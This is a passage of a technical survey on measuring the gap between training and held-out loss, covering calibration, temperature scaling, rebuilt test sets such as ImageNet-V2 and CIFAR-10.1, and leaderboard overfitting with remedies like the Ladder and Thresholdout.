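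An example with two problems and two models shows why. One model always gives the right answer to the first problem and the same wrong answer to the second, so it scores 50% however often it tries. The other gives the right answer to each problem with probability 0.1, so it scores 10% with one try but over 99% if it gets 50 tries and only one has to be right. Longer training had moved Llama towards the first kind of model. The score from a single attempt is a fair measure for a user who asks once, but a poor one for a system that generates many answers and checks them automatically.

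#### Changing the training loss

Networks trained with different losses can have the same accuracy and very different cross-entropy gaps. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (Hui, Belkin and Wright, 2023) compared cross-entropy, square loss and a combination of the two on more than 30 tasks. It measured calibration error by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy. On one text task with 20 classes, BERT (a pretrained language model) reached 80.8% accuracy with either cross-entropy or square loss. Its calibration error was 16 points with cross-entropy and 69 with square loss, which implies that its average confidence with square loss was only about 12%.

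Small logits give a small cross-entropy gap. If two networks are trained with different losses, the one with smaller logits could easily have the smaller gap, even if its probabilities are much less useful. Comparing their gaps therefore requires evaluating both with the same loss and comparing their error rates as well.

### What temperature scaling does

Temperature scaling keeps the parameters fixed and divides all the logits by one number T, which the researcher chooses to minimise the cross-entropy on validation data. Dividing by T does not change which logit is largest, so the network's answers, error rate and gap in error rate stay the same, but the cross-entropy gap changes. In the two-class example, it becomes the gap in error rate times z/T.

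For the late network, T = 1.88 lowers the confidence from 0.99 to 0.92, which matches its held-out accuracy. The held-out loss falls from 0.378 to 0.279, the training loss rises from 0.010 to 0.083, and the gap shrinks from 0.368 to 0.195. As T grows further, both losses approach ln 2 and the gap approaches zero, although the network still misclassifies 8% of new examples and no training examples. A small cross-entropy gap is therefore easy to produce and means little if reported alone.

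Guo and colleagues measured the effect on real networks. The losses are test cross-entropies:

| Network | Data | Test error | Loss before scaling | Loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 6.21% | 0.329 | 0.210 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 27.83% | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-100 | 44.92% | 1.664 | 1.656 |

On CIFAR-100, LeNet-5, a small network of an older design, makes 61% more mistakes than ResNet-110. Before scaling, its loss is only 11% higher, because ResNet-110 is so overconfident. After scaling, its loss is 59% higher.

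*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses this to split the loss into two parts. The refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible adjustment of the network's probabilities, and the calibration error is the part that the adjustment removes. The early network in the example is perfectly calibrated, so its loss of 0.325 is all refinement error. The late network's loss of 0.378 consists of 0.279 refinement error and 0.099 calibration error. The late network is therefore better at telling the classes apart, even though its total loss is higher.

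In their experiments, the two parts of the validation loss were lowest at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total was a compromise. They suggest choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. They trained a ResNet-18 ten times on each of three image datasets and applied temperature scaling to every chosen network. On CIFAR-10, their rule raised test accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered test loss from 1.015 to 0.983 with no clear change in accuracy, and on photographs of house numbers it made almost no difference.

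Wrong labels make the disagreement between test loss and test error larger. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 images that people had relabelled, with up to about 40% of the labels wrong. With more label noise, the test loss overfitted more compared with the test error. On the noisiest labels, the best temperature rose during training, as it would if the networks were becoming more overconfident. Temperature scaling made the loss and error curves agree again.

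One drawback of temperature scaling is that it usually lowers the network's confidence in its right answers as well as its wrong ones, because the best T is usually above 1, as *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) notes. Fitting T also uses the validation labels, which biases the scaled validation loss. The bias is likely to be small because only one number is fitted, but the scaled loss should still be measured on a separate test set.

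### Why the logged training loss is not the training loss

The running loss that software prints during training usually differs from the finished model's training loss. Most of the differences make the printed loss too high, which makes the gap too small.

Dropout and data augmentation usually make training examples harder to classify, which raises the logged training loss. Training software normally turns both off for held-out examples. The documentation for the deep learning library Keras lists dropout as one reason training loss can be much higher than test loss.

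**Running averages.** Keras displays the average loss over the batches of the current epoch, and the fast.ai library displays a moving average, according to a forum reply in *Train_loss at training is much more than the actual train_loss*. The losses on early batches were computed with a worse version of the network, so the average is higher than the current training loss as long as the network is improving. (The Keras documentation says the early batches bring the average "down", which is a mistake.) Suppose the training loss falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.6 during an epoch and the held-out loss at the end is 0.7. The displayed training loss is 0.8, which gives a gap of −0.1, but the actual gap is +0.1. The distortion is largest in the first epochs and almost disappears once the loss levels off.

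Label smoothing and mixup raise the logged training loss because their targets spread probability over more than one class. If the held-out loss uses the plain labels, the gap is too small by roughly the extra amount. Label smoothing moves a little probability from the correct class to the others. With ten classes and the usual smoothing of 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and the others get 0.01 each. A network that matches these targets exactly has a smoothed loss of 0.50, although its plain cross-entropy is only 0.09. Mixup trains on blends of two images with blended labels. For an even blend of two classes, the loss can't fall below ln 2, or 0.69.

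Adding a penalty, such as one on large weights, to the logged training loss but not to the held-out loss makes the gap too small. For example, Dölek and Sadeghzadeh add a penalty for disagreement between two dropout passes over the same input, but track plain cross-entropy on their validation data. Some optimisers shrink the weights directly instead of adding a penalty, which leaves the logged loss unaffected.

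Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and variance, which come from the current batch during training and from averages stored over many batches during evaluation. This difference can distort the gap in either direction. Noise from the other examples in the batch can raise the training loss, which shrinks the gap. But if the batches are small, the stored averages may fit the network badly, and *Towards Stabilizing Batch Statistics in Backward Propagation of Batch Normalization* (2020) warns that this worsens performance on evaluation data. The gap between a training loss measured in training mode and a held-out loss measured in evaluation mode is then too large. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) reduced the mismatch by freezing the stored statistics for the last 20 epochs of training. A network trained this way reached 25.2% error, even though it normalised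 over batches of only two examples in the first 80 epochs.

The measured gap turns negative when these effects raise the logged training loss by more than the true gap. For example, a user in the forum thread *Validation Log loss lower than Training* was training Inception v3, an image classifier, on 120 classes. At epoch 25 the training loss was 4.27 and the validation loss 3.48, so the gap was −0.79. But the network was doing worse on new images, with an accuracy of 25.7% on the validation images and 33.2% on the training images.

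A likely cause is a common training recipe for this architecture, which adds 0.4 times the loss of an auxiliary classifier during training only. If the user followed it and the two classifiers had similar losses, the main classifier's training loss was about 4.27/1.4 = 3.05 and the gap was about +0.43.

A correctly measured gap can be negative too. If the true gap is close to zero, sampling error in the held-out loss will put the measured gap below zero about half the time. The held-out examples may also be easier than the training ones. This can happen with the automatic validation split in Keras, which takes the last part of the data without shuffling. If the data are sorted by class or date, the two samples come from different distributions.

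### A protocol for a comparable measurement

Most of these problems disappear if the researcher measures the training loss again after training, in the same way as the held-out loss:

1. Save the parameters and make no further changes to them. To plot the gap over time, do this for each checkpoint.
2. Run the frozen network on both samples with the same code in evaluation mode, with dropout and random augmentation off and the stored batch-normalisation statistics in use.
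3. Compute the same loss on both, normally the plain cross-entropy on the original labels, without smoothing, mixing or penalties.
4. Report the training loss and the held-out loss as well as their difference.
5. Report the training and held-out accuracy beside them.
6. If the model will use temperature scaling, fit T on validation data, apply it to both samples, and give the losses before and after.

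The extra cost is one pass over the training set without any parameter updates, which is cheaper than an epoch of training. For a very large training set, a random sample of it will do, but the training loss then has a sampling error of its own. With k sampled training examples and m held-out ones, the standard error of the gap is

√(s_S²/k + s_T²/m)

where s_S and s_T are the standard deviations of the loss on the two samples. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly has nearly the same tiny loss on most training examples, so s_S is usually small and a modest sample is enough.

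The protocol leaves open the choice of loss, which depends on how the model will be used. A doctor who acts on a predicted probability of disease needs good probabilities, so cross-entropy measured after any scaling is a sensible choice. A program that sorts photographs into folders uses only the top answer, so the error rate matters more. For an agent, the rule for choosing actions must also be the same in the training and held-out measurements.

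## Rebuilt test sets: checking the estimate against fresh data

A held-out error of 7% means we should expect the model to get about 7% of new examples wrong. Researchers can check this by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they can to build a second test set, then scoring old models on it. Nobody could have tuned those models to a test set that did not exist yet, so the new score is a fair estimate of their error on whatever distribution the new examples came from. A network that fits its training data has almost no training error, so its gap is about equal to its test error, and the second test set checks both.

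### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht et al. (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years.

CIFAR-10's creators had picked its images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that search engines returned for a long list of nouns. Recht and colleagues found the noun behind each CIFAR-10 image and copied the proportions of the 25 most common nouns in each class. The most common noun in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", for example, so a set with more airliners would have been a different test. One researcher chose candidates by the original labelling instructions, and another threw out unclear ones. After removing near-duplicates of the original images, they had a test set of 2,000 images, called CIFAR-10.1. They ran no classifier on the images until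 the set was finished.

ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt ImageNet test set, has 10,000 images. Like the originals, they come from the photo site Flickr, and they were uploaded in a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. The grids also included images from the original validation set, which most ImageNet papers use as a test set, so Recht and colleagues could choose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

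Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. A ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.5% to 14.8%, so if its training error was near zero, its measured gap more than doubled.

The order of the models barely changed, however, and a straight line predicted the new accuracy well from the old one (both in per cent):

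CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first on the original test set also ranked first on the rebuilt one. On ImageNet, the first-ranked model dropped to third and the fourth-ranked model rose to first. The accuracies of these two ImageNet models on the original test set differed by 0.4 points.

These accuracies are for models from 2018 and earlier. According to *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021), the best models had by then reached 80.5% on ImageNet-V2.

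### Splitting the drop into parts

Write T for the old test set, T′ for the new one, and R′ for the population loss on the distribution that the new images came from. The increase in error is

R_T′(f) − R_T(f) = [R(f) − R_T(f)] + [R′(f) − R(f)] + [R_T′(f) − R′(f)]

Recht and colleagues use the same identity with the signs reversed, and name the parts as follows:

- R(f) − R_T(f) is the adaptivity gap. It is the amount by which the old test set understates the population loss, which can grow when researchers tune models on it.
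- R′(f) − R(f) is the distribution gap. It is the effect of any systematic difference between the two collections.
- R_T′(f) − R′(f) is the sampling error of the new test set. They call this part alone the "generalization gap", so in their paper the term has nothing to do with training loss.

Only the adaptivity gap makes the old estimate wrong, and therefore the measured gap between held-out and training loss. If the whole drop came from the distribution gap, the old score would have been correct for the old distribution, and the new images would be harder.

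Sampling error is too small to explain the drops. With 10,000 images, the 95% interval is at most ±1 point, and the 99.99% interval is at most ±2. But for a single model, the experiment cannot separate the other two parts of the drop, because it measures only their sum.

Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If the tuning had mostly fitted those particular images, the later models' advantage would shrink on new ones and the fitted lines would have slopes below 1, but both slopes were above 1.

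A slope of 1.69 looks as if better models cope better with new data, but there is a simpler reason for it. Recht and colleagues describe a model (which they do not present as the true explanation) in which each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s. The chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the accuracy α satisfies

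Φ⁻¹(α) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

Making all the images harder by the same amount lowers Φ⁻¹(α) by the same constant for every classifier. The VGG network's accuracy in the table fell from 93.0% to 84.9%, which gives a constant of 0.44. The last column applies that constant to the other CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Predicted with one constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
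| Shake-shake with cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 92.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.8% |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | (sets the constant) |
| Cudaconvnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.2% |

A single constant reproduces all the drops to within 0.6 points. A uniformly harder test set produces the steep slope at accuracies close to 100%, where a strong model has few borderline images to lose. On this scale the later models lost about as much as the earlier ones, so there is still no sign that they had gained more from test-set reuse. On ImageNet the constant is about 0.32 for the two weakest models and 0.34 to 0.36 for the stronger ones. This difference could be a small effect of reuse, but it is hardly larger than the sampling error.

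Recht and colleagues point out that one kind of overfitting would escape this test. If reuse had raised every model's score by about the same amount, the order and the slope would look just as they do. Their cross-validation experiment on CIFAR-10 is evidence against this. They moved the official test images into the training data, held out 10,000 of the old training images instead, and retrained three networks on each of five such splits. In 14 of the 15 cases the network did better on the newly held-out images than on the official test set. If years of tuning had fitted the official test images, the official score should have been the higher one. (Near-duplicates within the old data could raise both scores.)

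That leaves the distribution gap as the main cause, although the difference between the old and new images is hard to detect. Networks trained to tell old test images from new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Nine graduate students labelled the images that models found hardest in each set, and were on average 0.8 points more accurate on the new ones. Adding about 1,000 of the new images to the training set raised a VGG network's accuracy on the remaining new images from 84.9% to only 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in another.

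### Matching on a noisy measurement

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues could show how strongly the choice of images affects accuracy. They drew three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled Flickr pictures:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
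| Highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original validation set averaged 0.71 on the same measure. It was unclear why the matched set was so much harder when its selection frequency was almost the same.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the difference to the matching. About ten workers judged each image, so its measured selection frequency was a noisy estimate of the true one. Most pictures in the Flickr pool are worse examples of their class than those in ImageNet, which had already passed a selection. A Flickr picture that scores 0.75 is therefore more likely to have been overrated by chance, while an ImageNet picture with the same score is more likely to have been underrated. As a result, matching pictures by score gives the new test set lower true selection frequencies than ImageNet's.

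Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case, in which the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the pool and Beta(α + 1, β) in ImageNet. After matching on n workers' judgements, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new set has the ImageNet distribution and the rest has the pool's. With α = β = 2, the share with the pool's distribution is 29% for ten workers and 9% for 40. The bias disappears only in the limit of infinitely many workers.

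They then had 40 workers judge each image in ImageNet-V2 and in a sample of the original set. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, so ImageNet-V2, which had looked slightly easier, was harder. They used workers with better track records and higher pay, which probably explains why both figures are higher than the earlier ones. But they also found the bias in the data that Recht and colleagues had collected. When they repeated the matching with five workers' judgements instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

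To correct for the bias, they estimated how models would do on ImageNet-V2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the original. Using the 40 judgements directly reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but this still treats noisy estimates as true frequencies, though with less noise. The jackknife, a standard bias correction, reduced the drop to 4.6. Their preferred method, which fits a smooth distribution to the true frequencies, left 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 ± 1.0 points unexplained. It also reduced the slope of the line between old and new accuracy from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09.

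The correction attributes about 8 points of the drop to the distribution gap. The models did make those errors, but they are not evidence that the old validation set overstated the models' accuracy. The remaining 3.6 points could be adaptive overfitting, a further shift, or bias that the method missed. For example, the correction ignores that some workers select images more readily than others. Engstrom and colleagues could not divide the remainder among these causes because nobody can measure accuracy on the original distribution itself.

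Many photographs show several objects, but standard accuracy accepts only one label per image. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, re-scored 315 models. With one accepted label, accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-V2. When they accepted any valid label, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and under one point for 78 models. They also measured whether a model ranks all the valid labels at the top, giving equal weight to images with one, two or more labels. On that measure, the drop was 0 to 6 points.

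Anzaku and colleagues conclude that the drop in accuracy is largely an artefact of scoring. This relies on their finding that about 48% of ImageNet-V2 images have several valid labels, compared with 16% in the original. An earlier estimate they cite, based on 1,000 images from each set, was 34.4% for ImageNet-V2 and 30.0% for the original. Separate projects annotated the two sets, and if the ImageNet-V2 annotators were more generous, more answers would count as correct there and the accuracy gap would shrink without the models being any better. Anzaku and colleagues also find that some of the gap remains among images with the same number of labels.

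### Near-duplicates in CIFAR

When a test image has a near-copy in the training set, a network's result on it reflects memory as well as generalisation, which makes the measured gap too small. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, searched for such copies in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained a network, used its internal features to find the training image closest to each test image, and inspected the pairs by eye. In CIFAR-10, 286 test images had duplicates in the training set, and in CIFAR-100, 891 did. Including duplicates within the test sets, the proportions of test images with duplicates were 3.3% and 10%. Most duplicates were the same photograph with a different crop, colour or scale.

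Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images and called the result ciFAIR. The table gives test error rates for four of the six networks they trained.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 5.26% | 5.77% | 26.05% | 29.24% |
| Wide ResNet | 3.89% | 4.25% | 18.95% | 21.48% |
| DenseNet | 3.90% | 4.20% | 18.62% | 21.02% |
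| PyramidNet | 3.58% | 4.00% | 17.05% | 19.38% |

The average error of the six networks rose by 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. Their ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only Wide ResNet and DenseNet swapped places.

Duplicates caused only part of this rise. ResNet-110 made no mistakes on the 286 duplicated CIFAR-10 images, so leaving them out would raise its error from 5.26% to 5.41%. Its error actually rose to 5.77%, which means about 50 extra mistakes on roughly 325 replacement images, an error rate of about 16%. This is close to the 14.8% error that Recht and colleagues measured for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10.1. Different people picked the two sets of images, but both sets came from the images that CIFAR-10's creators left behind in Tiny Images. Recht and colleagues worried that these leftovers might be harder, and kept their test set small partly for that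 reason. By the same calculation, duplicates account for about 2.3 of the 3.2 percentage points by which ResNet-110's error rose on CIFAR-100.

Recht and colleagues counted near-duplicates more liberally and found about 800 in the CIFAR-10 test set. Removing them would lower a model's accuracy only from 93% to about 92.4%, so near-duplicates explain little of an 8-point drop. In *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), deleting near-duplicates from several test sets without replacing them also barely changed the results.

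### The lost MNIST digits

The best check would use a second random part of the original test data that nobody had seen. MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, leaving 50,000 that could have served this purpose, but these were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed them from the NIST originals, working out the undocumented image processing by comparing their output with the published training digits. To test the reconstruction, they also rebuilt the 10,000 official test digits, on which LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, had almost the same error as on the published versions (0.81% and 0.82%).

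| Classifier | Error on the official 10,000 | Error on the lost 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Fully connected network | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model tested (an ensemble) | 0.24% | 0.32% |

After 25 years of experiments on the official digits, all the classifiers did slightly worse on the lost ones, with error at most about 0.4 points higher. Adaptive reuse or chance may have caused the difference. Every classifier was tested on the same 10,000 official digits, so if those happened to be slightly easy, all the scores would be slightly too good. Only 48 people wrote almost half of those digits, which makes this more likely.

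The classifiers ranked in nearly the same order on both sets. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swapped places, but their errors on the lost digits differ by only about ten images. The best settings for nearest neighbours and for the support vector machine were also the same on both sets.

Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to pairing, since every classifier is tested on the same digits. Suppose that one classifier makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 digits and another makes 170, with 40 digits that only the first gets wrong and 10 that only the second does. This is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the second is better, even after correcting for 4,545 comparisons. The confidence interval for the first classifier's error rate widens much sooner. After 50 experiments it is 2% ± 0.5 points, which includes the second's 1.7%. The calculation assumes that researchers choose all the comparisons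 in advance, but they do not when each result suggests the next model. Theory and competition records give a better idea of how much harm this does.

### Rebuilding recent benchmarks

Researchers can rebuild language model benchmarks faster when a program can compute the answers. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn each mathematics problem into a template, a generator of new numbers and names, and a program that computes the answer. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the original problems and fresh versions of them. The benchmarks included GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, and Beyond-AIME, a set of hard problems that few people have used.

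| Benchmark | Original problems | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on fresh versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 58.3% | 57.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 79.2% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 84.5% | 70.3% |

All 16 models did worse on both AIME sets, and the drop was twice as large for the older one. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to familiarity with the published problems, a form of contamination. The evidence is good but indirect, because new numbers can also make a problem harder. In one of their examples, models carried over a feature of a square grid to a version in which it no longer applied. Scores changed little on the other two benchmarks, so rewriting does not always make problems harder, but it may have done so for AIME. The paper's 95% interval for the 2024 drop, 11.4 to 17.0 points, leaves out the variation from having only 30 problems.

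Model rankings were less stable here than for image classifiers. The rank correlation between old and new scores on AIME 2024 was 0.81, and GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth. If some models have memorised the published problems better than others, a leaderboard's ranking can be misleading as well as its scores. Researchers had trained nearly all the image classifiers on the same images, which left less room for such differences.

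A rebuilt test set can therefore show that a ranking survives a change of data, but a lower score on it has several possible causes. Recht and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers set aside a "super hold-out" at the start, drawn with the rest of the test data and hidden for several years. The distribution gap would then be zero, so any drop beyond sampling error would come from test-set reuse or leaks.

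Some recent benchmarks come with a second set of tasks. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), scores on held-out and public tasks differ by 2.7 points on average, and about 14 of every 15 pairs of entries rank in the same order on both sets. If the gap widens while the held-out tasks stay hidden, reuse or leaked tasks will be a more likely explanation than a difference in difficulty, because that difference has already been measured.

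## Leaderboards and repeated use of one held-out set

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their score on one shared test set. A researcher submits a model, sees its score, changes the model and submits again. The second model then depends on the test examples even if it was never trained on them, because the first score influenced the researcher's changes. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman et al., 2015) lists everyday cases of this, such as tuning settings, selecting input features and deciding when to stop training.

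### Many models fixed in advance

Testing many models does little harm if the researcher fixes the list before seeing any score. The union bound, which adds up the chances of error over all the models, gives a good guarantee for a short list but a useless one for a whole class of networks. On 10,000 examples, the 95% margin rises from ±1.36 percentage points for one model to ±2.3 for 1,000 models and only ±3.0 for a million.

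The best score on the list is still biased. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true error rate of 5% and make unrelated mistakes. The lowest error among them on 10,000 examples will be about 4.3%, but that model's expected error on a new test set is still 5%. This 0.7-point gap is well within the union bound's margin.

### Overfitting with random guesses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard attack that needs no skill in machine learning. In a simple case, the test set has m examples labelled 0 or 1 at random, so no predictor can do better than 50% on new examples.

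1. Submit k random lists of labels.
2. Keep the lists that score 50% or more.
3. For each example, take the majority vote of the kept lists, and submit the result.

With 10,000 examples, the score of a random list has a standard deviation of half a point. The kept lists are the luckier half, and on average they get about 50.4% of the labels right. One such list is almost worthless, but the vote combines about k/2 of them, and their small advantages add up. The vote is right on a test example with probability of about

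Φ( 0.56 × √(k/m) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After 1,000 submissions the leaderboard shows an accuracy of 57%, and after 10,000 it shows 71%. On new examples the vote is still right half the time.

Blum and Hardt proved that the inflation is of order √(k/m). They also showed that rounding the published scores prevents it only if the rounding is coarser than about 1/√m. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, rounded to five decimal places, which would stop the attack only on test sets of more than ten billion examples.

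The inflation of 7 points after 1,000 submissions is three times the union bound's margin of 2.3. The inequality still holds, but it must count every model the attacker could have submitted, which is far more than 1,001. The scores decided which of the 1,000 lists to keep, so the final submission could have been any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different votes. With that count, the union bound gives ±18.7 points.

A search that uses earlier scores to choose each new model can reach even more models. A score on 10,000 examples can take 10,001 values, so after 999 scores the next model could be any of 10,001⁹⁹⁹, by the count in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019). The margin is then ±68 points, which is too wide to be useful.

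An honest analyst can make the same mistake. Dwork and colleagues simulated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label independent of them, and used half for training and half as held-out data. Their analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label, kept only those whose correlation had the same sign in both halves, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both halves. The measured gap was therefore about zero, while the true gap was about 13 points, because accuracy on new data would be 50%.

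The simulation follows a 1983 example by the statistician David Freedman. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains it with an analyst predicting blood pressure from hundreds of variables about diet. If the analyst first picks the variables that look promising and then fits a regression to the same data, the result can look significant even when there is no relationship.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

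Both remedies limit how much a researcher can learn about the held-out examples from their scores.

Dwork and colleagues propose a procedure called Thresholdout, which stands between the researcher and the held-out set. For each model it does the following:

1. Compute the average loss on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, plus a little random noise, return the training loss.
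3. Otherwise, return the held-out loss with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget is used up.

Thresholdout measures the gap and releases information about it only when the gap is large. A researcher whose models don't overfit learns almost nothing about the held-out examples except that the two losses agree. The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that replacing any one held-out example would hardly change the probability of each answer. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

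In theory, the number of models a researcher can check this way grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them overfit, but the constants in the proof are large. Guaranteeing that every answer is accurate to within 5 points for 1,000 models, with a budget of ten, takes about 69 million held-out examples. Using a fresh test set for each of the 1,000 models would take about 2.1 million in total. Dwork and colleagues say the parameters in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they used less cautious ones in their simulation.

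Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, where only the best score so far matters:

1. Compute the held-out loss of the new submission.
2. If it is lower than the best published loss by more than a step size η, round it to a multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

A loss between 0 and 1 can improve by η only about 1/η times, so there are few possible sequences of published scores, and a union bound can cover all the models a researcher could reach through them. With k submissions and m held-out examples, the error of the best score is at most of order (log(km)/m)^(1/3). This bound grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root. With 10,000 examples and the best choice of η, the theorem gives a margin of about 16 points for 1,000 submissions, only slightly better than the 18.7 points for the majority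 votes, and about 18 points for 100,000 submissions.

The practical version of the Ladder has no fixed step size and publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the paired difference. Blum and Hardt attacked it with random lists on 4,000 labels, and the error in the published score was no larger than the best of k random lists would show by chance. They also reran a Kaggle competition on photo quality with 1,785 submissions. The Ladder's ranking was very close to the original, and the differences were not statistically significant.

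The Ladder gives no score to a submission that fails to improve on the best, so the gap for that submission can't be measured. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than m² adaptively chosen questions about m examples. The Ladder avoids this limit by withholding those scores.

### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle divides each competition's test set at random into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which examples are in which part. They see their public score throughout the competition, and the private score decides the winner. Since both parts come from the same distribution, comparing the two scores avoids the main problem with ImageNet-V2, where the new images may have been harder.

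*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) made this comparison for 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, and focused on the 34 scored by accuracy. In all but one of these, the private accuracy of the submissions closely followed their public accuracy. The exception used a non-random split.

The differences were larger but still small among the top 10% of submissions, which had probably adapted most to the public examples. In an insurance-purchase competition with 24,532 submissions, the public score was about one point too high, at accuracies of around 55%. In a speech recognition competition with about as many submissions, the public score was too low.

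For most competitions, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within two points and as often negative as positive. Five competitions had larger differences. One was the competition with the faulty split, and another had test data from only seven people, split by person. The other three had very small test sets, with 90, 100 and 209 examples in the smaller part. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

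Roelofs and colleagues also ran a stricter test. For each submission, they calculated how often a random division of its mistakes would produce a difference between the two scores as large as the real one. In the four competitions with the most submissions, differences that chance would rarely produce were most common among the top 10% of submissions, less common among all submissions and least common among each team's first submission. Adaptive reuse would cause this pattern, so there was probably a little adaptive reuse. But with a test set of 200,000 examples, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, and the calculation does not account for chance affecting similar submissions in similar ways.

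Roelofs and colleagues say their findings call into question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable. But Kaggle does limit reuse, by restricting how often participants can submit. The photo quality competition had 1,830 submissions from 200 teams, about nine per team. Participants also have a reason not to trust small gains on the public score, because they know the private score decides the prize. Researchers who publish results on academic benchmarks are often not judged on a private score. The Kaggle record is good evidence about many people using a test set with some care, but weaker evidence about a single group tuning on it thousands of times.

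### Why there was so little overfitting

Worst-case theory allows very large errors on popular benchmarks, and researchers have looked for reasons why these did not occur. Blum and Hardt suggest that many researchers behave like the Ladder without knowing it. If they only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, and ignore the exact scores of models that don't, they use very little information about the test set.

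Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and found that, on average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of images. If the models had the same accuracies but made unrelated mistakes, this figure would be 62%. Two models that make the same mistakes are lucky or unlucky on the same images, so testing the second adds little chance of a lucky score.

Mania and colleagues calculated that, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the ordinary union bound covers 257,397 models fixed in advance with a margin of ±1 percentage point. Taking the similarity between models into account, it covers about four times as many. For a fixed number of models, however, the margin shrinks by only about 4%, because it depends on the logarithm of that number.

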